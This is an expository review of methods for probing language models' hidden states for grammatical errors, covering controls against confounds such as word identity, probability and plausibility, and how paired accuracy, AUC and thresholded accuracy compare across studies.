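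Li and Kim found a distinction between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences in all 25 of their autoregressive models, including the smallest GPT-2, which is hard to reconcile with Davis and colleagues' result for the same model. The two lines of research have had little contact so far. Li and Kim say they know of only one earlier paper that probes sentence representations for grammaticality, by Wang and colleagues, although He and colleagues had also done so in 2024. Nobody seems to have repeated Davis and colleagues' 2022 design, which labels every word and uses real agreement errors, on later, larger autoregressive models.

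## Checking that the probe reads grammaticality and not something correlated with it

A probe that scores well has found some difference between the hidden states of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, but that difference may not be grammaticality. The ungrammatical sentences may contain rarer words, be less probable overall, or describe stranger events. A probe with enough parameters can also memorise its training labels, and its accuracy may then depend little on what the model has learned. A tester can check for each of these possibilities, usually with only a second set of sentences or labels.

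### What the probe learns from its labels

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a test for probes that do too much of the work themselves. They keep the words and the hidden states but replace the labels. Every word in the vocabulary draws one label at random and keeps it wherever it occurs. This is a control task. It has the same possible labels as the real task but no linguistic content, so a probe can do well on it only by recognising each word and memorising its label. The difference between the two accuracies is the probe's selectivity:

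$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

Their main example was part-of-speech tagging, which sorts words into 45 classes such as singular noun and adjective. The hidden states came from the first layer of ELMo, an LSTM language model from 2018.

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
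| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large probe gained a tenth of a point on the real task, and it learned random labels almost as well as real ones. Cutting its hidden layer to 10 units barely lowered its accuracy on the real task and made it much more selective. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, is the usual remedy for oversized probes, but it didn't help.

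The larger probe also often mislabelled singular proper nouns as plural when they ended in *-s*, as in *Environmental Systems Co.* Hewitt and Liang suspect that it picked up "looks plural" and "is a proper noun" separately and combined them itself. A probe with a hidden layer could combine the subject's number and the verb's number in the same way.

Belinkov's (2021) review of the method, *Probing Classifiers*, describes a wider dispute about probe size. Some researchers want the most complex probe available, because it gives the best estimate of how much information the states contain. Others count the probe's complexity against it. Both positions are reasonable, but they suit different questions, and a simple probe is the right choice for testing whether the model has already compared the two numbers.

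Belinkov also notes that control tasks suit properties of words and that it is less clear how to apply them to sentences. Agreement errors fall in between, because the label belongs to a word but depends on the sentence. *Are* is right in some sentences and wrong in others, so a probe can't solve a balanced test set by memorising a label for it.

A probe can score above chance on an unbalanced dataset by reading only the verb. Suppose 68% of the subjects are singular, as in Linzen and colleagues' Wikipedia sentences, and a researcher switches the verb's number in half of the sentences. Then 68% of the plural verbs are errors and 68% of the singular verbs are correct, so a probe that labels every plural verb an error and every singular verb correct is right 68% of the time.

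A control from research on a different property would catch this. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether a hidden state from a model's written-out reasoning will help the model solve the task when copied into another run. States from early in the reasoning help more often, so a probe could score well just by reading a state's position. The paper controls for this by training a second probe on labels shuffled among states at the same position. Probes trained on the real labels beat those trained on shuffled labels by an average of 0.28 AUC in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

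For agreement, the tester shuffles the labels within each verb form instead of within each position, first among the sentences with *are* and then among those with *is*. After shuffling, 68% of the *are* sentences are still labeled "error", so a probe that reads only the verb scores the same with real and shuffled labels, while a probe that reads agreement scores higher with the real ones.

Li and Kim use a simpler control. They train each kind of probe 100 times on random samples of 1,600 sentences, and repeat the procedure with the labels shuffled across all the training sentences. They count a kind of probe as successful if it is significantly more accurate than the same kind trained on shuffled labels and its average accuracy is at least five points higher.

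Shuffling the labels gives a baseline for chance but does not measure a probe's capacity to memorise. A random label on one sentence carries no information about any other sentence, so even a huge probe would score 50% on new sentences. Hewitt and Liang attach the random labels to words because words recur, so a probe that has memorised a word's label can use it in new sentences. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, omits this distinction and describes a control task simply as random labels for inputs. Li and Kim lose little by using the plainer control, since their probe is too simple to memorise much. But five points above chance is a low threshold, which a probe with 56% accuracy can pass.

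Selectivity can also be a misleading measure of a probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tests a method that reads out a property by prompting the model. The method scored 74.5% on a control task that gives each word a random label, only 20 points below its score on real parts of speech. By selectivity it would be the worst probe in the comparison, but another test in the same paper had shown the opposite. The paper attributes the contradiction to the assumption that hidden states can't encode random labels. They can, because each label depends only on the word, and hidden states encode which word they belong to. Low selectivity can therefore come from a powerful probe or from states in which the word is easy to recognise.

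### Word identity and topic

Hewitt and Liang found that word identity accounts for much of what probes achieve. When they replaced ELMo's trained layers with random ones, a linear probe still tagged the part of speech of 96.3% of words correctly, against 97.2% with the trained first layer. A tester should therefore run the same probe on an untrained network, or on fixed word vectors such as GloVe, which He and colleagues used, and report the difference in accuracy.

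Another baseline is a classifier that uses no hidden states. *False Sense of Security* (2025) examines probes that detect malicious requests to chat models. One probe was 99.6% accurate on new examples from the collection it was trained on, but 29.5% accurate on a different collection of malicious requests. The paper compares these probes with a Naive Bayes classifier that only counts short word sequences. If the classifier does as well as a probe, the probe may also have learned surface patterns.

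A baseline that only counts which words occur together can do well on agreement in short sentences. It can reject *The author laugh* without finding the subject, but in *The key to the cabinets are* it would be misled by *cabinets are*. Comparing the probe with this baseline is therefore useful only on sentences with attractors such as *cabinets*, where a probe that reads grammaticality should do much better.

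Li and Kim protect against word identity in a way that depends on how their probe works. The probe is the difference between the two groups' mean states, $\theta = \mu^1 - \mu^0$. Suppose that a state is a sum of features $f_k$, each along its own direction $d_k$. Then

$$\theta = \sum_k \left(\bar{f}_k^{\,1} - \bar{f}_k^{\,0}\right) d_k$$

where $\bar{f}_k^{\,1}$ and $\bar{f}_k^{\,0}$ are the feature's averages in the two groups. A feature contributes to the probe only as far as its average differs between them. One that varies wildly but has the same average in both drops out.

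Logistic regression doesn't have this property. Marks and Tegmark (2023) explain why in *The Geometry of Truth*, where they call the difference of means a mass-mean probe. When the direction of an irrelevant feature overlaps with that of the feature of interest, logistic regression tilts its weights away from the irrelevant feature to separate the training examples better. The weights then no longer point along the feature the researcher wanted to find. In their study of true and false statements, the two kinds of probe were about equally accurate in larger models, but moving hidden states along the difference-of-means direction changed the models' answers more. In one experiment with the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, this shift took the model 77% of the way from treating false statements as false to treating them as true, compared with 13% for the logistic regression direction.

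In a balanced set of agreement examples, the subject's number $s$ averages zero among both the correct and the faulty sentences, and so does the verb's number $v$. Both drop out of $\theta$, so only a match feature, or some cue other than the two numbers, can raise the probe above chance.

In the unbalanced set, with 68% singular subjects, the average of $v$ is 0.36 for correct sentences and −0.36 for faulty ones, so the probe reads the verb. Li and Kim prevent this by centring the states by token, which means subtracting from each state the average of all states at the same token. This removes $v$, since it is the same in every state at a given token, such as *are*. Working through the averages shows that $s$ then drops out of $\theta$ too, so centring by token completely corrects the imbalance in this simple case.

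At the end of a sentence the token is nearly always a full stop, so centring subtracts the same average from nearly every state and doesn't remove anything each state has retained about the verb. A probe that reads the full stop therefore needs balanced training sentences.

Li and Kim's control probes, applied at the token just before the error, had an accuracy between 2.6 points below and 1.7 points above that of shuffled labels, so the researchers chose a five-point margin. This control is uninformative for pairs that differ only in the verb, because the states at that token are identical. It is informative when the verb stays the same and the subject changes, as in *The cat eats* and *The cats eats*. The states at *cat* and *cats* differ, but neither sentence contains an error yet, so a probe that separates them is detecting content rather than grammaticality. The control doesn't work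 in BERT because the wrong verb also affects the states before it.

Transfer between grammatical phenomena gives stronger evidence that topic and vocabulary aren't responsible. In their second experiment, Li and Kim recounted the successful probes after excluding combinations whose training and test templates concerned the same phenomenon. Averaged over their 25 models, the success rate fell by only 4.1 percentage points at the critical word and 2.2 at the full stop. The success rate at the full stop ranged from 7.8% of combinations in the smallest Pythia model, with 14 million parameters, to 94.4% in Llama 3.1 8B.

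BLiMP's templates share a lot of vocabulary and tend to be about the same length, so probes could transfer between them partly because the sentences are similar. Li and Kim measured how similar each pair of templates was in length, shared words and the model's hidden states. Probes transferred better between similar templates. After a regression removed the part of the accuracy that similarity explained, the rest was still well above the shuffled-label baseline.

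In their fifth experiment, the researchers took the five models with the strongest results, trained probes on English sentences and tested them on German, French, Russian, Hebrew and Mandarin. In the two Llama models, English probes succeeded almost as often as probes trained on the test language. In OLMo 7B and Qwen3 4B, the success rate dropped sharply, though a fair number of probes still worked. The researchers connect the Llama result to training on text in many languages. Successful transfer is good evidence that a probe does not rely on English word forms or word frequencies, which are of little use in other languages. Failed transfer is harder to interpret, because a model may represent errors in each language separately.

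### Rare words

Two researchers named Li work on this question. Jane Li co-wrote Li and Kim, and Bai Li led an earlier study, *How is BERT surprised?* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2021), which looks for errors without training on them.

Bai Li and colleagues ran BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet on 1,000 sentences from the British National Corpus, a collection of ordinary English text. For each layer they fitted a multivariate Gaussian distribution, with mean $\hat\mu$ and covariance $\hat\Sigma$, to the hidden states of all the tokens. They then scored a new token by how unlikely its state is under that distribution:

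$$G(h) = -\log p(h \mid \hat\mu, \hat\Sigma) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(h - \hat\mu)^{\top}\hat\Sigma^{-1}(h - \hat\mu) + \text{constant}$$

A token's score grows with the distance of its hidden state from the centre, measured relative to how much states normally vary in each direction. A sentence's score is the sum of its tokens' scores. The paper calls the score surprisal, but "distance score" is a safer name because it measures how unusual a hidden state is, not how improbable a word is. The method uses no labels, so it cannot memorise them.

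On BLiMP, the distance score from RoBERTa's best layer, the eleventh of twelve, was higher for the ungrammatical sentence in 83.0% of pairs. GPT-2's word probabilities are about as accurate.

The scores in the lower layers mostly reflected word frequency rather than grammaticality. Bai Li and colleagues compared the scores of the tokens in 5,000 further sentences with how common each token is. The correlation was high in the lower layers of all three models, where common words had states near the centre of the distribution and rare words had states at the edge. The correlation weakened towards the upper layers, though a little remained at the top in BERT and RoBERTa.

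An error probe on a low layer can succeed by detecting rare words if the errors introduce them. Random insertions can do this, as in one of Wang and colleagues' training examples, where the inserted word is the surname *Krenz*. Agreement pairs make the problem easy to avoid. If each verb form appears equally often as the right form and as the wrong one, the grammatical and ungrammatical sentences contain the same verbs in the same numbers, so word frequency can't separate them.

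Bai Li and colleagues then asked whether different kinds of oddness show up in different layers. They used twelve sets of sentence pairs, three from BLiMP and the rest from psychological experiments on reading. For each set and layer, they divided the average difference in distance score between the odd sentence and its normal partner by the standard deviation of those differences. The table gives one set of each kind, all for RoBERTa. The accuracies are percentages of pairs, and the last column is for the preference test with the critical word blanked out.

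| Kind of anomaly | Example | Layers where this kind shows | Distance score | Preference test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word form | *These casseroles disgusts Kayla* | from 3 or 4 | 97.1 | 95.7 |
| Meaning | *Amanda was respected by some picture* | from 9 | 76.7 | 75.4 |
| Common sense | *Prosecutors accuse sheriffs of committing a crime* | none | 48.5 | 93.9 |

In RoBERTa, a wrong verb form makes the hidden states unusual several layers before a mismatch in meaning does, and a merely implausible event doesn't make them unusual at all. This is encouraging for reading grammar separately from plausibility, but the pattern has exceptions. Sentences like *The pilot amazed the airplane* are odd in meaning, yet they stood out in the early layers. In BERT and XLNet, only errors of word form stood out in any layer. The researchers warn against drawing conclusions from a few experiments, and note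 that early claims about separate brain responses to grammar and meaning later ran into exceptions.

Bai Li and colleagues left out the sentences with attractors, so their 97.1% result on agreement comes from pairs that a model might also get right just by counting word sequences.

A more basic limit is that the distance score can detect a mismatch that the model hasn't computed. Suppose that the state at the verb contains only $s$ and $v$, each with average 0 and variance 1, and that in ordinary text they have a correlation of $\rho$. The squared distance from the centre is then

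$$\frac{s^2 - 2\rho s v + v^2}{1 - \rho^2}$$

which equals $2/(1+\rho)$ when the numbers agree and $2/(1-\rho)$ when they don't. With $\rho = 0.9$ these are about 1.05 and 20. The Gaussian has learned from normal text that subject and verb go together, so it does the comparison itself, just as a probe with a hidden layer would, and a high distance score for *the key are* is no evidence of a match feature.

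### Improbable sentences

Grammatical errors make sentences less probable, so a probe for grammaticality could be separating probable from improbable text. Marks and Tegmark faced the same problem with truth, since true statements also tend to be more probable than false ones. Negation helped them separate truth from probability. After *The city of Paris is not in*, the most probable country is France, which makes the sentence false. The correlation between truth and log probability was 0.85 for plain statements about cities and −0.63 for negated ones.

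They also trained probes on text that was neither true nor false, some of it ending in the most likely token and some in the hundredth most likely. These probes separated true from false statements well on datasets where probable statements were mostly true, but did worse than chance on some datasets where probable statements were mostly false. A probe that reads probability can therefore be recognised by its failures on datasets where probability and truth disagree.

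Li and Kim apply this reasoning to grammar in their third experiment. For each test set, they drew training sentences from the other sets in BLiMP and from SCaMP, a second collection of templates. In one condition, the ungrammatical training sentences came from the 20% most probable and the grammatical ones from the 20% least probable. The formula for $\theta$ then gives probability the wrong sign in the probe. If the ordinary probes worked because of probability, this one should score at chance or below.

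Probe accuracy hardly changed when the ungrammatical training sentences were the more probable ones. Across the 25 models, the largest loss was 3.19 points, in one of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 models, and some models gained as much as 6 points. Making the grammatical sentences the more probable ones also had little effect, with changes between −2.6 and +1.5 points. Apart from the smallest models, nearly every probe that succeeded with ordinary training sentences also succeeded when the ungrammatical ones were more probable.

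In the five strongest models, successful probes averaged 66.6% accuracy on English sentences, 16.6 points above chance. The worst loss, 3.19 points, would be about a fifth of that margin. Still, the experiment rules out the idea that the probes mainly read the probability of the whole sentence.

### Implausible and otherwise odd sentences

People find sentences unacceptable for many reasons besides grammar. To test whether the probes also track these, Li and Kim collected 26 sets of grammatical sentences for their fourth experiment. Some sets contrast likely events with impossible ones, some contrast true statements with false ones, and others sort sentences by human ratings of qualities such as how easy a sentence is to picture.

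Probes trained on grammar succeeded on 11.2% of the tests with these other contrasts, and probes trained on the other contrasts succeeded on 11.5% of the tests of grammar. In the second experiment, where probes were both trained and tested on grammar, they succeeded on 55.9% of the tests. So the directions the probes learned for grammar and for the other contrasts overlap a little. The overlap was concentrated in a few of the 26 sets and strongest in GPT-2 Large. Since probes at the token before the error never exceeded the five-point margin, the 11% success rates are probably not just noise.

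SCaMP allows a more direct test, because each of its sets comes in a plausible and an implausible version. In the implausible version, the verbs don't suit their subjects or objects, so even the grammatical sentences are nonsense. A probe that detected general oddness would score all of these sentences alike. Li and Kim trained probes on the plausible versions and tested them on both. Accuracy was on average only 1.06 points lower on the implausible versions, and the largest average drop for any model was 4.34 points. Of the probes that succeeded on a plausible set, 90.2% also succeeded on its implausible version.

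Their last check removes the shared part of the signal. Let $\varphi$ be the difference of means for some other contrast, such as true against false. The new probe is

$$\theta' = \theta - \frac{\theta \cdot \varphi}{\varphi \cdot \varphi}\,\varphi$$

Since $\theta' \cdot \varphi = 0$, moving a state along $\varphi$ no longer affects the score. In one version $\varphi$ was the average over all 26 contrasts, and in another it was the single contrast most similar to $\theta$. The probes worked about as well as before.

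An unchanged result could mean that the projection removes nothing, so Li and Kim also set $\varphi$ to the average of 26 directions from other grammar probes. This made the probes useless, which shows that the projection does remove a signal that a probe's direction shares with $\varphi$. But each version removes only one direction, and the 26 contrasts may vary along many. Removing all 26 directions at once would be a stricter test and no harder to run.

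### Surprise at a single word

Even with these checks, the probe might be reading whether the last word was unexpected, since a hidden state might mark this and a wrong verb is usually unexpected. Reversing the probabilities of whole sentences doesn't control for this. An ungrammatical sentence can be among the most probable 20% because it is short and its other words are common, and still contain one word to which the model gave a much lower probability than the alternative.

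A probe could use a sentence's probability, because Wang and colleagues predicted average log probability from the hidden states with an $R^2$ between about 0.5 and 0.7. Their grammar probe was worse than probability at spotting implausible sentences, so it isn't just a copy of the probability, but it could still depend partly on sudden rises in surprisal.

To tell whether a probe reads agreement or surprise, a tester needs correct words that are more surprising than the errors. In the made-up example, the faulty *are* has a surprisal of 4.3 bits. A correct but rare continuation such as *glimmers* might have a probability of 0.0001, which is a surprisal of 13.3 bits. A probe that reads surprise should flag *glimmers* and pass *are*, and a probe that reads agreement should do the reverse. Pairs that the model gets wrong in the preference test are also useful, because the wrong verb is the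 less surprising one.

Two existing results are evidence that surprise doesn't fully explain what the probes detect. RoBERTa gave *sheriffs* a lower probability than *defendants* in the example above, and its preference was right on 94% of such pairs, yet the distance scores didn't distinguish the sentences. A low-probability word therefore doesn't always produce a detectable difference in the model's states. The agreement probes of Davis and colleagues also almost never flagged learners' other mistakes, many of which must also be surprising words. But both results come mainly from masked models, and the open question is about autoregressive ones.

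A probe may also be reading how familiar a word sequence is. In White and Arase's tests, common pairs like *sergeants have* accounted for part of the attractors' effect. Li and Kim intend to test sentences with invented words, which contain no familiar sequences. Until someone runs such a test, we can't tell from success on common words whether the probe reads grammar or familiarity.

Li and Kim's checks also average over many kinds of grammatical error. Only six of the 201 sets in the probability experiment were BLiMP agreement templates. If reversing the probabilities had lowered scores by ten points on those six and had no effect elsewhere, the average would have fallen by 0.3 points. A claim about agreement therefore requires repeating the checks on agreement sentences alone.

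## Comparing the probe and the probabilities on the same sentences

Once a probe has passed these checks, a researcher can compare it with the model's probabilities, but the two accuracies are not directly comparable. A preference test compares two sentences that differ in only one word, so the effects of everything they share, such as topic, length and rare nouns, cancel out. An error probe usually scores one sentence at a time against a fixed cutoff, so those features can affect the result. If a model prefers the right verb in 95% of pairs and a probe classifies 75% of single sentences correctly, the gap might come entirely from the difference between the two tasks.

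### Three metrics for one set of scores

Both methods can give every sentence a number $f(s)$ that should be higher when the sentence is grammatical. For the probabilities, $f(s)$ is the log probability of the sentence. For a probe it is $w \cdot h + b$, with the sign flipped if the researcher trained the probe to flag errors. Take $N$ minimal pairs, where $s_i$ is the grammatical member of pair $i$ and $s'_i$ the ungrammatical one. Paired accuracy is the share of pairs in which the grammatical sentence scores higher:

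$$\text{paired accuracy} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\left[f(s_i) > f(s'_i)\right]$$

The AUC compares every grammatical sentence with every ungrammatical one, whatever pairs they come from, and counts a tie as half:

$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{N^2} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \sum_{j=1}^{N} \left(\mathbb{1}\left[f(s_i) > f(s'_j)\right] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{1}\left[f(s_i) = f(s'_j)\right]\right)$$

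Thresholded accuracy is the share of single sentences on the right side of a cutoff $\tau$:

$$\text{thresholded accuracy} = \frac{1}{2N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left(\mathbb{1}\left[f(s_i) > \tau\right] + \mathbb{1}\left[f(s'_i) \le \tau\right]\right)$$

A logistic probe has a natural cutoff, the score at which its predicted probability of an error is 50%, but researchers have to choose a cutoff for sentence probabilities.

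Suppose a model assigns log probabilities of −20 to the grammatical sentence and −24 to the ungrammatical one in one pair, and −40 and −44 in another. The grammatical sentence is more probable in both pairs, so paired accuracy is 1.0. The AUC compares each grammatical sentence with each ungrammatical one. The grammatical sentence is more probable in three of the four comparisons, all except −40 against −24, so the AUC is 0.75. No cutoff classifies more than three of the four sentences correctly, and a cutoff of −30 gets only two right.

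A probe can also rank sentences correctly but label many of them wrongly. Suppose it gives the grammatical sentence in one pair a 0.45 probability of being grammatical and the ungrammatical sentence 0.30, and gives those in another pair 0.40 and 0.10. Both grammatical sentences outscore both ungrammatical ones, so paired accuracy and AUC are 1.0. But all four probabilities are below 0.5, so the probe labels every sentence ungrammatical and its thresholded accuracy is 0.5. This can easily happen when the test sentences differ from the training sentences in a way that shifts all the scores together.

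Thresholded accuracy can also make a probe look better than it is. The one-sided probe that flags *the key are* but never *the keys is* reaches 75% accuracy, but its paired accuracy and AUC are both 0.5.

On larger sets, a rough model shows how the metrics relate. Suppose that the scores of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences are both normally distributed with the same standard deviation, that their averages lie $d$ standard deviations apart, and that the two scores within a pair have a correlation of $\rho$. With $\Phi$ for the cumulative normal distribution,

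$$\text{paired accuracy} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}}\right), \qquad \text{AUC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right), \qquad \text{best thresholded accuracy} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{2}\right)$$

The AUC and thresholded accuracy depend only on $d$, which measures how well the score separates good sentences from bad ones. Paired accuracy also rises with $\rho$, because subtracting one sentence's score from the other's cancels the irrelevant variation they share, so a method can reach a high paired accuracy with a small $d$ if the pairs are closely matched.

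### Probes ahead of probabilities in six models

Wang and colleagues compared the two methods on the same test sentences. They trained logistic probes on 80% of a set containing the 50,000 newspaper and book sentences and corrupted versions of them, and used the other 20% to choose the layer and the strength of the penalty on large weights. About a third of the corrupted sentences had random words inserted, a third had words deleted, and a third had neighbouring words shuffled. To check the labels, they had Claude Opus 4.6 judge 5,000 of the corrupted sentences, and it rejected about 94% of them.

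They ran the probes on BLiMP and two other collections, CoLA and SyntaxGym. CoLA contains 10,657 single sentences, mostly examples from the linguistics literature, and experts consider about 70% of them acceptable. SyntaxGym has 2,412 sentences in groups of matched versions. The researchers used the AUC partly because a program that called every CoLA sentence acceptable would be right about 70% of the time but have an AUC of 0.5. For the probabilities, they used the average log probability per token.

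The table gives the range over the six models, from the lowest end of any 95% confidence interval to the highest.

| Test | Metric | Probabilities | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLiMP | paired accuracy | 0.75–0.80 | 0.80–0.88 |
| BLiMP | AUC | 0.58–0.62 | 0.71–0.79 |
| CoLA | AUC | 0.62–0.70 | 0.74–0.82 |
| SyntaxGym | AUC | 0.49–0.56 | 0.55–0.71 |

The probe did better than the probabilities in all six models on every test, although for OLMo-3-7B the two intervals overlap on SyntaxGym and touch on BLiMP pairs. Its lead was bigger on single sentences than on pairs. On BLiMP, it led by about 1 to 13 points in paired accuracy and about 10 to 21 points in AUC.

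BLiMP's categories give a less uniform picture. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B on four of them:

| Category | Paired accuracy, probabilities | Paired accuracy, probe | AUC, probabilities | AUC, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | 0.82 | 0.94 | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| Determiner-noun agreement (*these cat*) | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.66 | 0.94 |
| Anaphor agreement (*The cats licked itself*) | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.69 | 0.89 |
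| Ellipsis (leaving out repeated words) | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.69 |

On subject-verb agreement, the probe scores higher than the probabilities on both metrics. The same is true in four of the other five models, and in the fifth, OLMo-3-7B, the two methods tie at 0.88 on pairs. On anaphor agreement, where a word like *itself* has to match the noun it refers to, the probabilities score higher on pairs and the probe scores higher on AUC. This happens in all six models, so two researchers who each reported a different one of these metrics would reach opposite conclusions about which method is better.

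The normal model helps explain the reversal. Solving its equations for $d$ and $\rho$ with the agreement figures for Llama 3.1 8B gives the following estimates.

| Subject-verb agreement | $d$ | $\rho$ | Best thresholded accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities | 0.4 | 0.91 | 0.58 |
| Probe | 1.4 | 0.59 | 0.76 |

The estimates are rough, because the category combines six templates and the real scores won't be exactly normal. But they show that the probabilities barely separate the two kinds of sentence and depend heavily on the pairing. As Hu and colleagues explain, a string's probability depends largely on how likely its message is, and the two sentences in a pair share a message. For anaphors, the same calculation gives a $d$ of 0.7 and a $\rho$ of 0.94 for the probabilities, and 1.7 and 0.51 for the probe. The probabilities separate the anaphor sentences much less well than the probe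 does, but they do better on the pairs because pairing helps them more.

The last column of the table also shows that comparing different metrics can reverse the result. The probe scores higher than the model's probabilities on any single metric, but a researcher who compared the probe's thresholded accuracy (about 76%) with the model's preference score (82%) would conclude that the model chooses the right verb more reliably than its hidden states mark the wrong one.

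Wang and colleagues also ran their English-trained probes on other languages, and the Dutch results show the same reversal. In all four models they tested in Dutch, the probabilities did better on pairs (0.75 to 0.86, against 0.69 to 0.84 for the probe) and the probe had the higher AUC. The reversal did not appear in Chinese, where the probe did better on both metrics in every model.

### Does the probe know something different?

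The probe might be better than the probabilities at detecting anything odd, not just bad grammar. To test this, the researchers used three sets of sentence pairs, 2,430 sentences in all. Both sentences in each pair are grammatical, but one is less plausible, as in *The actor won the award* and *The actor won the battle*. The probabilities did substantially better than the probe on these pairs. This fits their low $d$ on grammar, since a score that responds to every kind of implausibility will be a noisy measure of any one kind.

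This is good evidence about the probe but weaker evidence about the model. Training on sentences with random insertions and shuffled words would do little to make a probe sensitive to whether an actor can win a battle. The same hidden states may well encode plausibility along another direction, which a probe trained on plausibility labels could find.

The two scores also rank sentences differently. Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two scores put the sentences in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated, was between 0.23 and 0.31 on BLiMP, between 0.34 and 0.47 on CoLA, and between 0.09 and 0.30 on SyntaxGym. The researchers take this as a sign that the probe's score isn't just the probability in another form. They are right, but we should expect low correlations when the order of the probabilities depends mainly on the messages, and we can learn little from them about whether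 the two methods get the same pairs wrong.

Adding the log probability to the probe as an extra input made no consistent difference. Either the probabilities contain no further information about grammaticality, or the probe can already get that information from the hidden states, which predict the log probability fairly well.

The probe learned from up to 80,000 labelled sentences, while the probabilities needed no labels. Some of the probe's lead probably comes from this training, which lets it ignore the message. But the probe doesn't need thousands of weights. The researchers used a penalty that sets most weights to zero to pick out the most useful numbers in the hidden states of all layers, and a probe that used only 0.01% of them, about ten numbers, still worked on BLiMP. The labelled sentences also contained few agreement errors, if any, so the probe can't have learned the rule for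 verbs from them.

### A simpler probe and smaller models

In their first experiment, Li and Kim made the same comparison with a simpler probe and a wider range of models, from 14 million to 14 billion parameters. They trained their difference-of-means probe on samples of 1,600 examples from linguistics papers and a syntax textbook, and tested it on all 67 BLiMP templates. For each model, they report the probe's thresholded accuracy, its paired accuracy, and the paired accuracy of the probabilities.

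The probe's thresholded accuracy was generally lower than the paired accuracy of the probabilities, but these two scores are not directly comparable. When the probe was also scored on pairs, the difference between the methods ranged from 13.4 points in favour of the probabilities to 6.89 points in favour of the probe. The difference tended to shift towards the probe as model size increased, with a correlation of 0.79 with the logarithm of the number of parameters.

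Small models can thus choose between two sentences fairly well while a simple probe finds little in their final states. In the smallest Pythia model, the probe succeeded on only 9 of the 67 templates, compared with 63 in the largest Qwen3 model. This is possibly because a model needs the subject's number only when it predicts the verb, but a probe at the full stop can succeed only if some trace of the error lasts until the end of the sentence. Larger models have more room for such traces. Experiment 1 doesn't test this explanation.

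The averages also hide large differences between templates. The probe did better in nearly every model on some templates, and the probabilities did on others. Noise alone would not produce gaps this consistent across models. Li and Kim conclude that the two methods complement each other and that probabilities alone may underestimate what a model encodes.

### Why the two studies read differently

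Wang and colleagues found the probe ahead in every model, while Li and Kim found it ahead only in the larger ones. The studies conflict less than this suggests, because Wang and colleagues' smallest model has about a billion parameters, whereas many of Li and Kim's are far smaller, and the probabilities did best in those. The remaining difference is the size of the probe's lead, which on BLiMP as a whole reached about 13 points for the logistic probes and never exceeded 7 for the difference-of-means probe.

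Layer choice probably accounts for some of this. Wang and colleagues picked the best layer for each model, always a middle one, while Li and Kim used only the last layer, where the hidden state mostly serves to predict the next token.

The kind of probe matters too. If the hidden states in both groups follow normal distributions with the same covariance $\Sigma$, the linear direction that best separates them is

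$$w \propto \Sigma^{-1}(\mu^1 - \mu^0)$$

The difference of means leaves out the $\Sigma^{-1}$, so it is the best direction only when the states vary equally in all directions. Otherwise, unrelated variation between sentences adds noise to its score, and logistic regression can learn to avoid that noise. Logistic regression therefore gives a better estimate of how well a linear probe can do, while Li and Kim's probe is a better test of how plainly the model encodes the distinction.

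The differences in training data could favor either probe. A logistic probe has much more to learn from with up to 80,000 sentences than with 1,600. But linguists' examples contain subtle contrasts like those in BLiMP, which randomly shuffled words lack. If similarity to the test mattered most, Li and Kim's probe should have had the advantage.

Wang and colleagues' probability baseline averages log probability over tokens, which suits single sentences of different lengths but can favour the wrong member of a pair when the two have different numbers of tokens. This doesn't affect most agreement pairs, but for BLiMP as a whole a researcher should use the total log probability for paired accuracy and the average for the AUC, or report both.

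The two studies share three models (OLMo-2-7B, Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.1 8B). Training both kinds of probe on the same layers of these models, with each of the two training sets, would show how much the kind of probe and the training set each affect the results.

### A common metric from research on facts

Researchers who study factual knowledge have had to make the same kind of comparison, and their solution carries over well. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, asked whether language models encode more facts than they express in their answers. For a question $q$, let $\Omega$ be all the pairs of a correct answer $a$ and a plausible wrong answer $\tilde{a}$. With any method $S$ of scoring answers, they define the model's knowledge of the answer as

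$$K_q(S) = \frac{1}{|\Omega|} \sum_{(a, \tilde{a}) \in \Omega} \mathbb{1}\left[S(q, a) > S(q, \tilde{a})\right]$$

When there is one correct answer and one wrong one, the average of $K_q$ over questions equals paired accuracy. The definition doesn't depend on where the scores come from, so it applies equally to a probe on the hidden states and a probability from the output.

For example, the Volvo B58 is a bus, but B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. Gemma 2 9B had six candidate answers to the question of which company makes the Volvo B58. Two were correct (*Volvo* and *Volvo Buses*) and four were wrong (such as *BMW*), which makes eight pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. The probability of the answer ranked three pairs correctly, and the length-normalised probability ranked two. The probability that the model, when asked, calls a proposed answer correct ranked five pairs correctly,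 and the probe ranked all eight.

Gekhman and colleagues ran the comparison on instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B, using about 1,700 questions per model on spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels. For each question they sampled 1,000 answers from the model, added the true one if it was missing, and had another language model grade them. The probe's average $K$ was significantly higher than that of the best output score for every model and every kind of fact. The relative gap averaged 40% (for example, 0.70 against 0.50), and was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama.

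Their definition of hidden knowledge requires the probe to beat the best of the output scores. In their tests, the best was always the score from asking the model whether a proposed answer was correct. If they had compared the probe only with the plain probability, the gap would have looked larger, especially for Llama.

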